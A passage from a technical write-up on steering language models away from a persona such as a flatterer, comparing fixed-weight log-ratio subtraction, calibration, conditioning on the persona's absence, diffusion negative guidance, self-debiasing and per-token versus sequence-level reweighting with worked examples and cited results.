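GeDi normalises by length because this version generated texts of varying length more reliably. Normalising prevents the runaway in the 200-token example, but it also discards real evidence, because the posterior depends on the average log-ratio and not on how much text supports it. An average of 0.05 is weak evidence over 20 tokens (a ratio of 2.7) and very strong evidence over 200 (a ratio of 22,000), yet GeDi's formula gives both texts the same probability. Since α is fitted to labelled examples, that probability may be about right for texts of the same length as those examples.

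The division also changes the steering, because a candidate for the 200th token moves GeDi's log-odds a tenth as much as a candidate for the 20th with the same log-ratio.

### Classifiers trained on labelled text

Persona prompts come with no labelled examples, but we can look at how well a classifier of the same form does when it has them. In *Generative or Discriminative?*, Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained text classifiers from scratch on nine datasets, varying the network from 1 to 12 layers and the training data from 128 examples to the full set, for 2,835 runs in all. One generative type puts each label before the text and picks the label that makes the text most probable, as the persona ratio does with two prompts. The discriminative type, an encoder, predicts the label directly.

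With 12 layers and little data, the generative classifier was more accurate than the encoder. But on SST-5, a set of film reviews with five grades of sentiment, the encoder's probabilities matched the observed frequencies well at every amount of data. A classifier that has learned little can still be calibrated if its probabilities stay close to the base rates. Calibration stayed flat or got worse as the networks grew.

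None of these classifiers used prompts or general pretraining, so the comparison is little help in estimating how far off a persona posterior will be. It does show that a classifier can be accurate but poorly calibrated even when it has learned p(text | label) from real labelled text. The distribution a model produces under the prompt "You are a Sycophancy assistant." was not learned from text with that label.

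### Tests of coherence

Probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the outcomes actually occur, and coherent if they are consistent with one another. Coherence is easier to test because it requires no labels.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests a condition called the martingale property. A model sees some coin flips and predicts the next one. If it first generates several more flips itself, its prediction should be the same on average, because the generated flips add no information about the coin.

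In the main experiment, models saw 50 flips of a coin with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads and continued the sequence. When they generated 25 more flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian reasoner, though GPT-4 was the main exception. Violations were more frequent over 100 flips. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the test. Falck and colleagues conclude that learning from examples in a prompt is not Bayesian, at least in the models of that time.

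The result is evidence against treating the model as a reasoner that assumes one fixed hidden cause, which the mixture reading requires when that cause is the writer. But the test applies to data whose order doesn't matter, unlike the words in a text, and it didn't involve personas.

The persona ratio can't fail one form of this test. In the four-word example the posterior equalled the prior on average, and the same holds for any two prompts, even two that have nothing to do with each other, because the average ratio under the reference prompt is

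Σ p0(x) × p1(x) / p0(x) = Σ p1(x) = 1

as long as p0 gives every token some probability. A more informative check is whether the ratio ever breaks through its ceiling of one divided by the posterior, because incoherent pairs of prompts can fail it.

The ceiling follows from the law of total probability, by which the overall probability of an event is the average of its probabilities under each possible hidden cause, weighted by how likely each cause is. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested whether the probabilities stated by seven current models obey this law. In one item, several news sources report on whether a factory will close. The correct probability of closure is 0.307, which is the chance that one newspaper is careful times the chance of closure in that case (0.258 × 0.114), plus the same product for the case where it is careless (0.742 × 0.374). Potash asked for each of these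 numbers in a separate conversation and compared the model's direct answer for closure with the one calculated from its other answers.

The average gap in log-odds ranged from 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 0.12. Near a probability of one half, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate random variation from lasting inconsistency. Haiku, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had a lasting inconsistency of 0.27 to 0.35, which varied from item to item, so no fixed correction would remove it.

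Coherent answers can still be wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers missed the true log-odds by 0.34 on average, partly because some items describe frequencies only in words such as "usually". Stated answers also differ from next-token probabilities, so a model that reaches a consistent 0.307 by reasoning may still give p0 and p1 that fit no common distribution.

### Fitting a slope and an intercept

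The usual repair takes a sample of replies that people have labelled as flattering or not, computes each reply's summed log-ratio, and fits

calibrated log-odds = a + b × score

Logistic regression finds the intercept a and the slope b that make the true labels most probable. We can then check on a second set of labelled replies whether, for example, about 70% of those scored near 0.7 are flattering. As long as b is positive, this adjustment keeps the replies in the same order, so it can't make a poor detector better at separating flattering replies from others.

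The slope b is equivalent to a weight. Multiplying the sum by b multiplies every token's log-ratio by b, which raises its persona ratio to the power b, so subtracting the corrected log-ratio with weight 1 is the same as subtracting the raw log-ratio with weight b.

Bayes' rule adds the score to the logarithm of the prior odds, and the intercept a takes the place of that term in the fitted formula. Its value therefore depends on the share of flattering replies in the labelled sample. Suppose half the sample is flattering and the fit gives a = 0 and b = 0.1. A reply with a raw score of 40 then has log-odds of 4 and a probability of 0.98. The raw score alone would have given odds of about 2 × 10¹⁷. If only 1% of replies in use are flattering, the log-odds fall by 4.6 and the probability drops to 0.36.

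A slope and an intercept can't correct every error. Lowering the intercept by 6 cancels the error exactly in the 200-token example, but overcorrects by 4.5 for a 50-token reply, where the error is only 1.5. If replies vary in length, the correction needs a separate term for the number of tokens. In the catchphrase example, a slope of 0.1 is right for a text that uses the phrase ten times, but it nearly erases the evidence from a text that uses it once.

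The labelled replies also have to resemble the replies being judged. Van Leeuwen and van Doremalen found that their correction carried over from one test set to another, but both sets came from the same collection of newspaper text read aloud, and they caution that the result might differ in another domain.

### Errors that change the subtraction

In subtraction, normalisation cancels the error from a wrong prior, along with any other error that is equal for all the candidates at one position. This removes most of the posterior's errors.

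| Error | Persona posterior | Subtraction at a fixed weight |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong prior or intercept | Log-odds off by a constant | Unchanged |
| Errors accumulated over earlier tokens | Log-odds off by their total | Unchanged |
| Every log-ratio too large by the same factor | Too close to 0 or 1 | Same as using a larger weight |
| Wrong ratio for particular words | Wrong if the text contains those words | Those words become too rare or too common |

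(Methods that set the weight from the posterior at each step lose this protection.)

The error of 0.03 per token belongs in the last row. It can't apply to every candidate word at once, because the probabilities under each prompt must add up to 1. At weight 1, it makes the affected words about 3% rarer relative to the rest, which a reader would hardly notice but which is enough to make the classifier's probabilities unreliable.

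Larger errors about single words matter. Suppose real flatterers, to seem candid, say "risky" with a probability of 0.20 instead of the 0.10 the model predicts under the flatterer prompt, and "great" with a probability of 0.50 instead of 0.60. Subtraction with the correct values would lower the probability of "risky" from 0.39 to 0.24 and make "flawed" the most likely word. Recalibrating with a slope and an intercept wouldn't reveal this error.

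A classifier may not need calibrated probabilities to steer a model well. *Margin-calibrated Classifier Guidance for Property-driven Synthesis Planning* (Laabid and Garg, 2026) studies a model that writes out the ingredients for a target molecule token by token, while a trained classifier pushes it towards a desired type of reaction. The push succeeds only if the classifier favours the desired token strongly enough to outweigh the model's own probabilities. If the model gives another token 20 times the probability of the desired one, the classifier must favour the desired token by more than 20 to 1 when its weight is 1, or more than about 4.5 to 1 when its weight is 2.

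Laabid and Garg argue that ordinary training for accurate probabilities rarely produces such gaps, because reaction data contain too few examples of the rare combinations that matter. So they train the classifier to make the right token's combined score exceed that of the model's most probable token by a set margin. "Calibrated" in their title refers to this margin, not to observed frequencies.

On 190 target molecules, the share with a complete synthesis route rose from 16.8% without guidance to 78.4% with guidance by reaction type, and to 95.3% with guidance towards similar starting materials. The reaction types and starting materials used for guidance came from known routes, to simulate an expert's choices. The gain also depended on the generator being weak without guidance. A generator trained on different data solved 81% of the molecules without guidance and 91% with either kind. Laabid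 and Garg could train their classifier to produce the gaps that steering requires, whereas in a plain persona contrast the gaps depend entirely on the two prompts and the weight.

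## Is subtracting a persona the same as conditioning on its absence?

Conditioning on absence means sampling from the reference distribution restricted to text that the persona did not write. The next token then comes from r, the distribution of all the other writers in the mixture that put a ceiling on the persona ratio. With π for the current persona posterior, that mixture was p0 = π × p1 + (1 − π) × r, and solving it for r gives

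r(x) = (p0(x) − π × p1(x)) / (1 − π)

The rule subtracts the flatterer's share of each token's probability and rescales the rest. *Online Class Posteriors for Interpretable and Controllable Discrete Diffusion* compared this NOT operation with a fixed weight. In the running example, the flatterer has a posterior of 0.2 and contributes 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.12 of the 0.30 that "great" has under the reference. The other writers contribute the remaining 0.18, and dividing by their posterior of 0.8 gives "great" a probability of 0.225.

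| Next token | Reference p0 | Flatterer p1 | Given the flatterer's absence | Subtraction with w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.225 | 0.095 |
| sound | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 0.227 |
| risky | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.2875 | 0.394 |
| flawed | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.175 | 0.284 |

The two operations therefore give very different results. Conditioning on the flatterer's absence raises the combined probability of the two critical words to only 0.46, while subtraction raises it to 0.68. Under conditioning, "great" keeps three quarters of its probability, because writers who aren't flatterers also call plans great. "Sound" rises slightly, although subtraction lowers it. Conditioning raises a word's probability exactly when the word's ratio is below 1.

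All this assumes that the reference covers every writer. If it covers only one rival, such as the stern critic, ruling out the flatterer leaves just p0. We should then ignore p1, because subtracting it would produce an exaggerated critic.

### Rewarding words for being unlike the persona

By Bayes' rule, the posterior after token x is π times the token's ratio. The exact rule can therefore also take the form

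r(x) = p0(x) × (1 − posterior after x) / (1 − π)

Subtraction with a weight of 1 divides p0(x) by the posterior probability of the flatterer after x. Conditioning on absence multiplies p0(x) by one minus that posterior. Both operations penalise words that are evidence for the flatterer, but they treat the remaining words very differently.

Two words that a flatterer rarely uses might have ratios of 0.1 and 0.01. If the prior probability that a flatterer is writing is 0.2, the first word lowers it to 0.02 and the second to 0.002. The probability that someone else is writing is then 0.98 or 0.998, so conditioning on absence favours the second word by less than 2%. Subtraction favours it tenfold, because it keeps rewarding a lower ratio even after the flatterer has been almost ruled out.

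No token can gain more than a factor of 1 / (1 − π) from conditioning on absence, which is 1.25 here. The same limit holds for whole texts. When we multiply the rule's factors along a text, each denominator cancels the numerator before it, and what remains is

probability given absence = p0(text) × (1 − final posterior) / (1 − prior)

If the prior probability of a flatterer is 0.2, conditioning on its absence can make a text at most 25% more likely than under the reference, and this happens when no flatterer would write it. Subtraction has no such limit, because the ratio it divides by can be arbitrarily close to zero.

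### The posterior odds as a weight

Rearranging the exact rule brings it closer to subtraction:

r(x) = p0(x) − [π / (1 − π)] × (p1(x) − p0(x))

The term in square brackets is the posterior odds, 0.25 in the example. So conditioning on absence, like the subtraction rule, subtracts a weighted difference between the two runs, but it subtracts probabilities rather than their logarithms. When conditioning, the posterior determines the weight.

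For ratios near 1 the two are nearly the same. Write ℓ for the log-ratio of a token, so that its ratio is exp(ℓ). The exact rule in logarithms is

log r = log p0 + log(1 − π × exp(ℓ)) − log(1 − π)

At ℓ = 0 the last two terms cancel. The slope of the expression at that point, meaning how fast it changes as ℓ grows, is −π / (1 − π). For small ℓ, then,

log r ≈ log p0 − [π / (1 − π)] × ℓ

This is the subtraction rule with w set to the posterior odds. With w = 0.25 it gives 0.234, 0.291, 0.292 and 0.183 for the four words after normalising, close to the exact 0.225, 0.3125, 0.2875 and 0.175. The remaining error arises because the slope changes with ℓ. The slope at each ℓ is minus the posterior odds *after* that token, which are 0.67 for "great" and 0.07 for "flawed". A single weight of 0.25 therefore lowers "great" too little and raises "flawed" too much.

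Using a constant weight means assuming the same posterior at every token of every text. A weight of 1, for instance, corresponds to odds of 1, or a posterior of one half. But the posterior changes as the text goes on. In the example it rises to 0.4 after "great", so the weight at the next token should be 0.67, and it falls to 0.067 after "flawed", so the weight should be 0.07.

To see what constant suspicion does, suppose the other writers always choose among the four words with the probabilities 0.225, 0.3125, 0.2875 and 0.175, and the flatterer's probabilities also stay fixed. Only the posterior changes, and with it the reference, which is the mixture of the two. These are the resulting probabilities of "great":

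| Posterior | Under the reference | Subtraction with w = 1 | Given the flatterer's absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.229 | 0.046 | 0.225 |
| 0.20 | 0.300 | 0.095 | 0.225 |
| 0.90 | 0.563 | 0.523 | 0.225 |

Subtraction cuts "great" to a fifth of its probability when a flatterer is almost certainly not writing, even though there is nothing to remove. If a flatterer almost certainly is writing, subtraction hardly changes anything, because a reference dominated by the flatterer resembles the flatterer prompt and all the ratios are close to 1.

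Setting the weight to the odds corrects the direction of this error but only part of its size. At a posterior of 0.9 the weight is 9, which is large enough that even modest ratios fall outside the range where the approximation holds. For "flawed", the approximation gives 0.281, while the exact value is 0.175.

### A fixed weight on a number line

The same problem occurs in image generation, where it is easier to visualize. Image models handle words like "without" badly, so users often enter a negative prompt, which describes what the picture should not contain. The standard method subtracts that prompt's influence with a fixed weight.

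Numbers on a line give a simpler example than images. Half the numbers come from a bell curve centred at −2, which is the unwanted class, and half from one centred at 2. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1. Conditioning on the absence of the unwanted class leaves only the curve at 2, unchanged. Subtraction with a weight of 1 gives a density proportional to p0² / p1, which has almost all its probability in a new bell curve centred at 6. The original distribution is about 3,000 times denser at 2 than at 6. Numbers near 6 get high probability only because they are even less typical of the unwanted class than numbers near 2 are.

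*Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments of this kind with several bell curves on a line. A fixed negative prompt completely failed to reproduce the wanted curves. The paper's method, when given the exact posterior, produced the same result as guidance towards the wanted curves.

They derive the method from the target p(x) × (1 − p(c | x)), where c is the unwanted class. A diffusion model works with the gradient of the log-probability, the direction in which to change a noisy image to make it more likely. The chain rule gives

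∇ log(1 − p(c | x)) = −[p(c | x) / (1 − p(c | x))] × ∇ log p(c | x)

where ∇ stands for the gradient. By Bayes' rule, the gradient on the right is the model's prediction for class c minus its general prediction, which is the quantity that a fixed negative prompt subtracts. The correct weight on it is again the posterior odds. For images this is more than an approximation, because each denoising step is tiny and the slope is all that matters. Choosing a token is a jump from one word to another.

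The method computes the posterior from the two predictions themselves. At every step, it measures the squared distance from the new, slightly less noisy image to the prediction for the unwanted class and to the general prediction, then adjusts the log-posterior by the difference. This is equivalent to adding up log-ratios along a text, but for images.

The raw sum needs correcting because evidence against the unwanted class comes in much larger amounts than evidence for it. If the unwanted class is cats, a model trained only on cats predicts trucks very badly, while a general model predicts both cats and trucks fairly well. Koulischer and colleagues scale the evidence down, typically by a factor of about 0.2, add a small constant that shifts it towards the unwanted class, and keep the posterior between fixed limits. The scaling factor does the same job as the slope in a calibrated classifier.

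### Results on images

The main tests used a second model, trained only on one class, to remove that class from an image model's output. They covered MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object). A separate classifier counted the remaining forbidden images and checked whether the other nine classes still appeared equally often. On CIFAR10, at settings strict enough to let few forbidden images through, the dynamic weight preserved both image quality and class balance better than a fixed weight did for each of the four classes shown. It also beat Safe Latent Diffusion, an earlier method that uses a rule of thumb to decide when to apply guidance.

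A smaller test used Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to check what happens when there is nothing to remove. The prompt "English breakfast" usually produces an egg, so "egg" is a relevant negative prompt and "The view of a skyline" is an irrelevant one. With the irrelevant prompt, the dynamic weight fell to zero and the picture barely changed. The fixed weight still altered the picture, including a tea cup in one example. Similarly, subtracting a flatterer persona can lower the probability of "great" even when the text is unlikely to come from a flatterer.

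The evidence from Stable Diffusion is thin. Koulischer and colleagues used five prompts and did not use an object detector to confirm that the eggs were gone. They also warn against reading too much into the one-dimensional examples, since a failure there need not be as severe in a space with thousands of dimensions. Fixed negative prompts are popular because they often work, and the paper says more research is needed to learn how much the theoretical flaw matters at scale.

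### When the posterior approaches 1

The posterior odds are very sensitive to small errors in the posterior when it is close to 1. A posterior of 0.90 gives a weight of 9, 0.99 gives 99 and 0.999 gives 999. Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Concept Removal Guidance* and note that practical versions therefore have to cap the posterior.

The exact rule for text has the same problem. In its rearranged form, the rule multiplies any error in p1(x) by the posterior odds. If the flatterer prompt gives a word 0.01 too much probability, the result is off by 0.0025 at a posterior of 0.2 and by 0.09 at a posterior of 0.9.

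Choi and colleagues' second objection is that the absence of a concept can be poorly defined. In a set of ten image classes, "not a cat" means one of the other nine. But for a free-form description such as "violence", they argue, everything else is not a single coherent class, so the posterior has no unique normalisation. Personas have the same problem, because the probability that the writer is a flatterer depends on which other writers the reference prompt is supposed to represent.

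Their alternative drops the posterior and instead estimates how strongly the unwanted concept is present, using a score built from the log-ratio between the unwanted prompt and no prompt. If the score is below a threshold, the method leaves the model's prediction unchanged. Above the threshold, it makes the smallest change that brings the score back down to it, so the weight grows in proportion to the excess rather than rising sharply as the odds do. Choi and colleagues found that multiplying this correction by a further factor above 1 helped in practice. They report that the method blocks more prompts designed to elicit forbidden images while preserving the quality of harmless images.

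### Classes that overlap

Chang, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *ContrastiveCFG* that the dynamic weight removes too little. In their illustration, the data form three clusters: two contain only blue points, and the third contains both blue and red. A fixed negative weight against red shifts the two blue clusters out of place. The dynamic weight leaves them in place but still produces points in the mixed cluster.

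That is what conditioning on absence should do, because the mixed cluster contains blue points and a rule that removed them would misrepresent the blue class. Chang and colleagues want a stronger guarantee, that the result shouldn't look red at all. For many users this is the more natural request. Someone who asks for "no flattery" may be unhappy that 22.5% of plans still get called great, even if honest advisers would do the same.

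Their method shrinks the weight towards zero as the two predictions move apart and keeps it near its full value while they agree. They tested 100 pairs of similar ImageNet classes, such as the malamute and the Siberian husky, asking for one member of each pair while steering away from the other. A fixed weight produced the wanted class in 49.6% of images, compared with 83.1% for the dynamic weight and 91.0% for their method. The unwanted class appeared in 0.04%, 1.1% and 0.7% of images respectively, so all three avoided it almost completely and differed mainly in how often they also lost the wanted class.

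With text prompts, the gaps were smaller. On pairs of positive and negative prompts that overlap without contradicting each other, an AI judge rated whether each image contained what it should and lacked what it shouldn't. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the fixed weight scored 0.730, the dynamic weight 0.748 and ContrastiveCFG 0.778. For the larger SDXL model, the dynamic weight scored 0.779, below the fixed weight's 0.793. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution their method samples from has no known formula, so the method improves the images without defining what "not" means.

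### Sampling with a learned classifier

Takagi and Sugiyama (2026), in *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, keep the definition and try to sample from it correctly. Their target is

p(x) × (1 − p(c | x))^λ

With λ = 1 this is conditioning on absence, and a larger λ avoids the unwanted class more strictly. They criticize the dynamic weight because it estimates the posterior from one image's own path, with an error of unknown size that extra computation doesn't reduce.

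Their method generates many images together and trains a classifier along the way to estimate p(c | x). Training a classifier normally takes examples of both classes, and here nobody has examples of "not c". The mixture identity supplies the missing half. If p is the general distribution and π is the share of class c in it, then for any quantity f,

average of f over "not c" = (average of f over p − π × average of f over c) / (1 − π)

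This is the exact absence rule applied to averages instead of single tokens. It requires a value for π, from prior knowledge or an estimate. The method then uses the classifier to give each image a weight, discards images with low weights and duplicates those with high ones. Under some technical conditions, the result converges to the target as the number of images grows without limit.

Takagi and Sugiyama tested this on random arrangements of 12 bell curves in three dimensions, 3 of them unwanted. Because the correct answer is known, they could measure both how much of the unwanted class was left and how far the whole result was from the right distribution. These are averages over 50 trials, and lower is better in both columns:

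| Method | Average posterior of the unwanted class | Distance from the correct distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance with the true answer | 0.012 | 1.5 |
| No guidance | 0.253 | 3.6 |
| Fixed weight, 0.5 | 0.068 | 9.7 |
| Fixed weight, 1 | 0.018 | 20.5 |
| Dynamic weight, strength 1 | 0.052 | 1.6 |
| Dynamic weight, strength 2 | 0.015 | 3.5 |
| Takagi and Sugiyama | 0.012 | 1.8 |

The fixed weight of 1 removes the unwanted class almost perfectly, but its samples are much further from the correct distribution than samples drawn with no guidance, because it concentrates them on a few of the nine permitted curves. It would look excellent if we measured only how much of the unwanted class remained. Despite its approximations, the plain dynamic weight comes closer to the correct distribution than every method except guidance with the true answer, though it leaves four times as much of the unwanted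 class as the new method does.

In a test with Stable Diffusion, the prompt described a café terrace under a starry sky, which often produces images in Van Gogh's style. The method reduced a detector's average score for that style to 0.235, about the same as the 0.238 that Takagi and Sugiyama got by generating a large pool of images and keeping the least Van Gogh-like quarter. This took 128 images at a time and a λ of 16. With 64 images, the score was 0.276. A λ of 16 is far from plain conditioning on absence. An image with a 10% posterior of being in the style keeps only 0.9^16, or 19%, of its weight, compared with 90% under plain conditioning.

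Applying the same exponent to the flatterer, with λ = 4, gives "great" 0.082, "sound" 0.304, "risky" 0.376 and "flawed" 0.239 after a single step. This suppresses "great" slightly more than subtraction with a weight of 1 does, but it moves less probability to "risky" and "flawed" because it doesn't reward words for being unlike flattery.

### The exact rule for text

The exact rule is simpler to apply to text than to images. The vocabulary is finite, so a program can calculate the rule for every token and doesn't need the approximation with posterior odds. Like subtraction, this takes only two runs of the model. At each step the program computes p0(x) − π × p1(x) for every token, replaces negative results with zero, rescales, and picks a token. It then multiplies π by that token's ratio, p1(x)/p0(x).

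The posterior update doesn't need an approximation with squared distances either. The cluster's move from 2 to 6 has only a mild counterpart in a single step, because probability can't leave the vocabulary. But very large weights do move probability to odd words within it.

The exact rule is hard to apply because it needs the posterior π at every step, whereas fixed-weight subtraction never uses it. If the program wrongly estimates π as 0.6, the formula gives "great" 0.30 − 0.6 × 0.60 = −0.06, and replacing this with zero bans the word. Small errors can add up to a mistake this large. With a prior of 0.2 and log-ratios that are each 0.03 too high, the estimate passes 1 after 54 tokens of perfectly neutral text. Capping the posterior and scaling down the evidence, as in the image methods, would prevent the worst errors, but the "exact" rule would then have several tuned constants.

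The flatterer's share of the model's predictions under a default assistant prompt is also unknown. If that share is small, conditioning on the flatterer's absence will correctly change almost nothing, and any remaining flattery comes from the assistant's own character. A user who wants less of it is asking for a different assistant. Subtraction may achieve this, but the subtraction weight then expresses a preference and has no correct value.

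Stating in the prompt that a text lacks a trait conditions on someone having bothered to say so, which is different from conditioning on the trait's absence. Schick and colleagues rejected this approach for that reason when they designed their early method for steering text. A text introduced with the words "The following text is not racist" is probably one that somebody could mistake for racist, or that at least has something to do with racism. "The sun is shining" would be a strange continuation, though it is not racist.

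### Self-debiasing, a one-sided rule

The method Schick and colleagues proposed in 2021, self-debiasing, describes the unwanted trait in a prompt such as "The following text contains a threat:" and penalises only the words that this prompt makes more likely. It starts from the difference in probability

Δ(x) = p0(x) − p1(x)

and then sets

new probability ∝ p0(x) if Δ(x) ≥ 0, and p0(x) × exp(λ × Δ(x)) if Δ(x) < 0

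where λ, the decay constant, controls the strength. In the experiments the multiplier never goes below 0.01. Without that floor, some words would end up with a probability so small that a computer stores it as zero.

In the running example, only "great" has a negative difference, −0.30. With λ = 10 its multiplier is exp(−3), or about 0.05, and the four probabilities become 0.021, 0.420, 0.350 and 0.210. The other three words keep their original proportions, so "risky" does not become more likely relative to "sound", even though it is less typical of a flatterer. In this respect self-debiasing is closer to conditioning on absence than subtraction is. The exact rule also uses the same difference, since r(x) equals p0(x) plus the posterior odds times Δ(x).

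Unlike the exact rule, self-debiasing takes the exponential of the difference between the two probabilities, which penalizes common words most. At λ = 10, a word that goes from 0.30 to 0.40 under the unwanted prompt loses 63% of its probability. A word that goes from 0.0001 to 0.01 loses only 9%, although its 100-fold increase is far stronger evidence of the trait.

Schick and colleagues tested the method with GPT2-XL on 1,225 openings chosen because they lead many models to write toxic text. They steered the model away from six attributes at once, including threats and profanity, and scored 20-token continuations automatically. They also measured perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts ordinary text, on Wikipedia articles.

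| Method | Average rate of the six attributes, % | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 39.4 | 17.5 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 28.8 | 17.6 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 50 | 20.8 | 19.2 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 100 | 17.6 | 21.4 |
| List of 403 banned words | 27.2 | not given |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 32.8 | 18.8 |

Human raters confirmed the trend on 100 of the openings. At λ = 100, the average rate of the attributes fell from 25.2% to 12.7%, and the raters found the text slightly more fluent and coherent, even though its perplexity was worse.

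Self-debiasing also uses a fixed strength, and it probably fails in the same place as fixed-weight subtraction. One opening already quotes a man cursing at a mother. GPT2-XL continued it by repeating a death threat, and the self-debiased model with λ = 10 wrote exactly the same words. A plausible explanation is that the text was by then so clearly threatening that a prompt announcing a threat barely changed the predictions, leaving almost no difference to penalise. The exact rule would raise the weight at this point to compensate for the shrinking difference.

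A second weakness appeared with traits that are less tied to particular words. Kumar, Ma and Zeligson (2023), in *Diagnosing and Debiasing Corpus-Based Political Bias and Insults in GPT2*, repeated the experiment with GPT2-XL at a strength of 50. Scores for the original six attributes fell by 50% on average, in line with the first study, but scores for two new attributes, insults and political bias, fell by only 27% and 21%. The method did make the most typical words rarer, such as "Trump" in the political texts and curse words in the insults, but text can be partisan or insulting without those words.

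## What is lost when the reweighting is done one token at a time?

A user who asks for less flattery wants a less flattering reply, but the subtraction rule changes only the next token at each step. The same formula can also reweight whole replies. The two procedures generally give different distributions, even though a reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

### One total or many

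The sequence-level target applies the weight to complete texts and normalises once:

target(text) = p0(text) × (p1(text) / p0(text))^(−w) / Z

Z is the total of the numerator over every possible text. Per-token reweighting applies the weight at each step and divides by a new total every time:

N = Σ p0(x) × (p1(x) / p0(x))^(−w), with the sum running over every token x

In the flatterer example with w = 1, this total was 1.585. Multiplying the steps of an n-token text together gives

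per-token probability of the text = p0(text) × (p1(text) / p0(text))^(−w) / (N₁ × N₂ × … × Nₙ)

The numerator is the same as in the target. But Z is a single number for all texts, while each N depends on the words before it, so the product of the Ns differs from text to text.

For a positive weight, N is at least 1, and it equals 1 only where the two prompts give every possible next token the same probability. This is because the persona ratio r averages 1 under the reference and the curve r^(−w) bends upwards, so any spread in the ratios lifts the average of r^(−w) above 1. Per-token reweighting therefore gives less probability than the target does to texts that pass through many points where the two prompts lead to different predictions.

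These totals are easy to overlook. In *Progress by Pieces*, Park, Jang and colleagues (2025) describe guidance for models that generate an image token by token. They give the correct formula for each token, but then write that the whole image follows the same formula with whole-image probabilities. That would be true only if the totals were equal for every image. They had just cautioned that the corresponding claim about diffusion models is generally incorrect. The slip doesn't affect their experiments, which never use the whole-image formula.

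### The future correction

Per-token reweighting can reproduce the target if each token gets one more factor. To find it, take the target's probability for all texts that begin with the words so far plus a candidate token x, and add them up. The parts that concern x and the parts that concern its continuations f separate:

target(x | text so far) ∝ p0(x) × (p1(x) / p0(x))^(−w) × C(x)

C(x) = Σ p0(f) × (p1(f) / p0(f))^(−w), with the sum running over every continuation f

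C(x) is the future correction. The probabilities of f in it take both the text so far and x as given.

The sum is closely related to the Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two distributions P and Q differ. For an order a other than 1, its definition is

D_a(P ‖ Q) = 1 / (a − 1) × log Σ P(f)^a × Q(f)^(1−a)

It is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. As a approaches 1 it becomes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(P/Q) under P. Higher orders give more influence to outcomes that are much likelier under P than under Q. Setting a = 1 + w, with P as the reference's continuations and Q as the persona's, turns the sum inside the logarithm into C(x), so

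C(x) = exp(w × D_(1+w)(continuations under p0 ‖ continuations under p1))

The target therefore raises a token's probability according to how much the model's predictions under the two prompts will differ after it, regardless of whether the token itself sounds like something a flatterer would write.

The correction factor can become very large. Suppose a reply can either stop now or go on for 20 words, each drawn independently with the four probabilities in the flatterer example. The factor is 1 for stopping, because nothing follows, and 1.585^20, or about 10,000, for going on. The sequence-level target thus strongly favours replies with many places to differ from a flatterer's. If every candidate led to the same 20 words, the factor of 10,000 would cancel and per-token reweighting would be exact.

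Tan and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their form of the contrast, which has a separate base distribution. Their correction is an average over all continuations under the base distribution. The quantity averaged is the ratio of a continuation's probability under the positive prompt to its probability under the negative prompt, raised to the power of the weight. Because the correction involves three distributions, it doesn't reduce to a Rényi divergence between two. They note that the decomposition is already known in reinforcement learning, where it describes the value of future rewards. Leaving out the correction causes no error at the last token of a text, and computing it exactly is as hard as computing Z.

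### A two-token reply

In a simple example, replies are two tokens long and w = 1. The first token is either A, which begins a verdict on the plan, or B, which begins a question about it. Each has a probability of 0.5 under both prompts. After A, "great" and "flawed" have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 under the reference, and 0.9 and 0.1 under the flatterer. After B, "when" and "where" each have a probability of 0.5 under both prompts.

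At the first position every ratio is 1, so per-token reweighting leaves A at 0.5. The corrections for the two tokens are

C(A) = 0.5² / 0.9 + 0.5² / 0.1 = 2.78

C(B) = 0.5² / 0.5 + 0.5² / 0.5 = 1

The sequence-level target therefore gives A a probability of 2.78 / 3.78 = 0.735. The last column of the table shows the exact result of conditioning on the flatterer's absence, with a prior of 0.2.

| Reply | Reference p0 | Flatterer p1 | Per-token subtraction | Sequence-level target | Given the flatterer's absence |
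|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, "great" | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.074 | 0.20 |
| A, "flawed" | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.662 | 0.30 |
| B, "when" | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.132 | 0.25 |
| B, "where" | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.132 | 0.25 |
| Total for A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.735 | 0.50 |

Flatterers and other writers are equally likely to open with a verdict (A), so learning that the writer isn't a flatterer leaves the probability of A at 0.5, whatever the prior. The sequence-level target still raises the probability of A, because A can lead to "flawed", the only word in this example that a flatterer rarely uses. Under that target, two thirds of the replies call the plan flawed.

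So the sequence-level target doesn't mean "not a flatterer" either. In this example, it is further than per-token subtraction from conditioning on absence. Its total variation distance from that distribution (the largest difference between the probabilities the two give to any event) is 0.36, compared with 0.15 for per-token subtraction. Correcting the per-token rule to match the sequence-level target would therefore move it further from conditioning on absence.

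The target is justified if we treat the log-ratio as a reward, because it is then the best compromise between the reward and the penalty when both apply to whole replies. Someone who accepts that goal should want the correction. But the goal includes opening more replies with a verdict, which a user who only wanted honest verdicts didn't ask for.

### When no correction is needed

Many steering methods multiply p0 by a factor F that depends on the text. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) gives a general condition for choosing one token at a time without loss. The factor for an unfinished text must equal the average of F over all the ways the model might finish it. The token-by-token rule p0(x) × F(text with x) / F(text so far) then accounts for how the text might continue.

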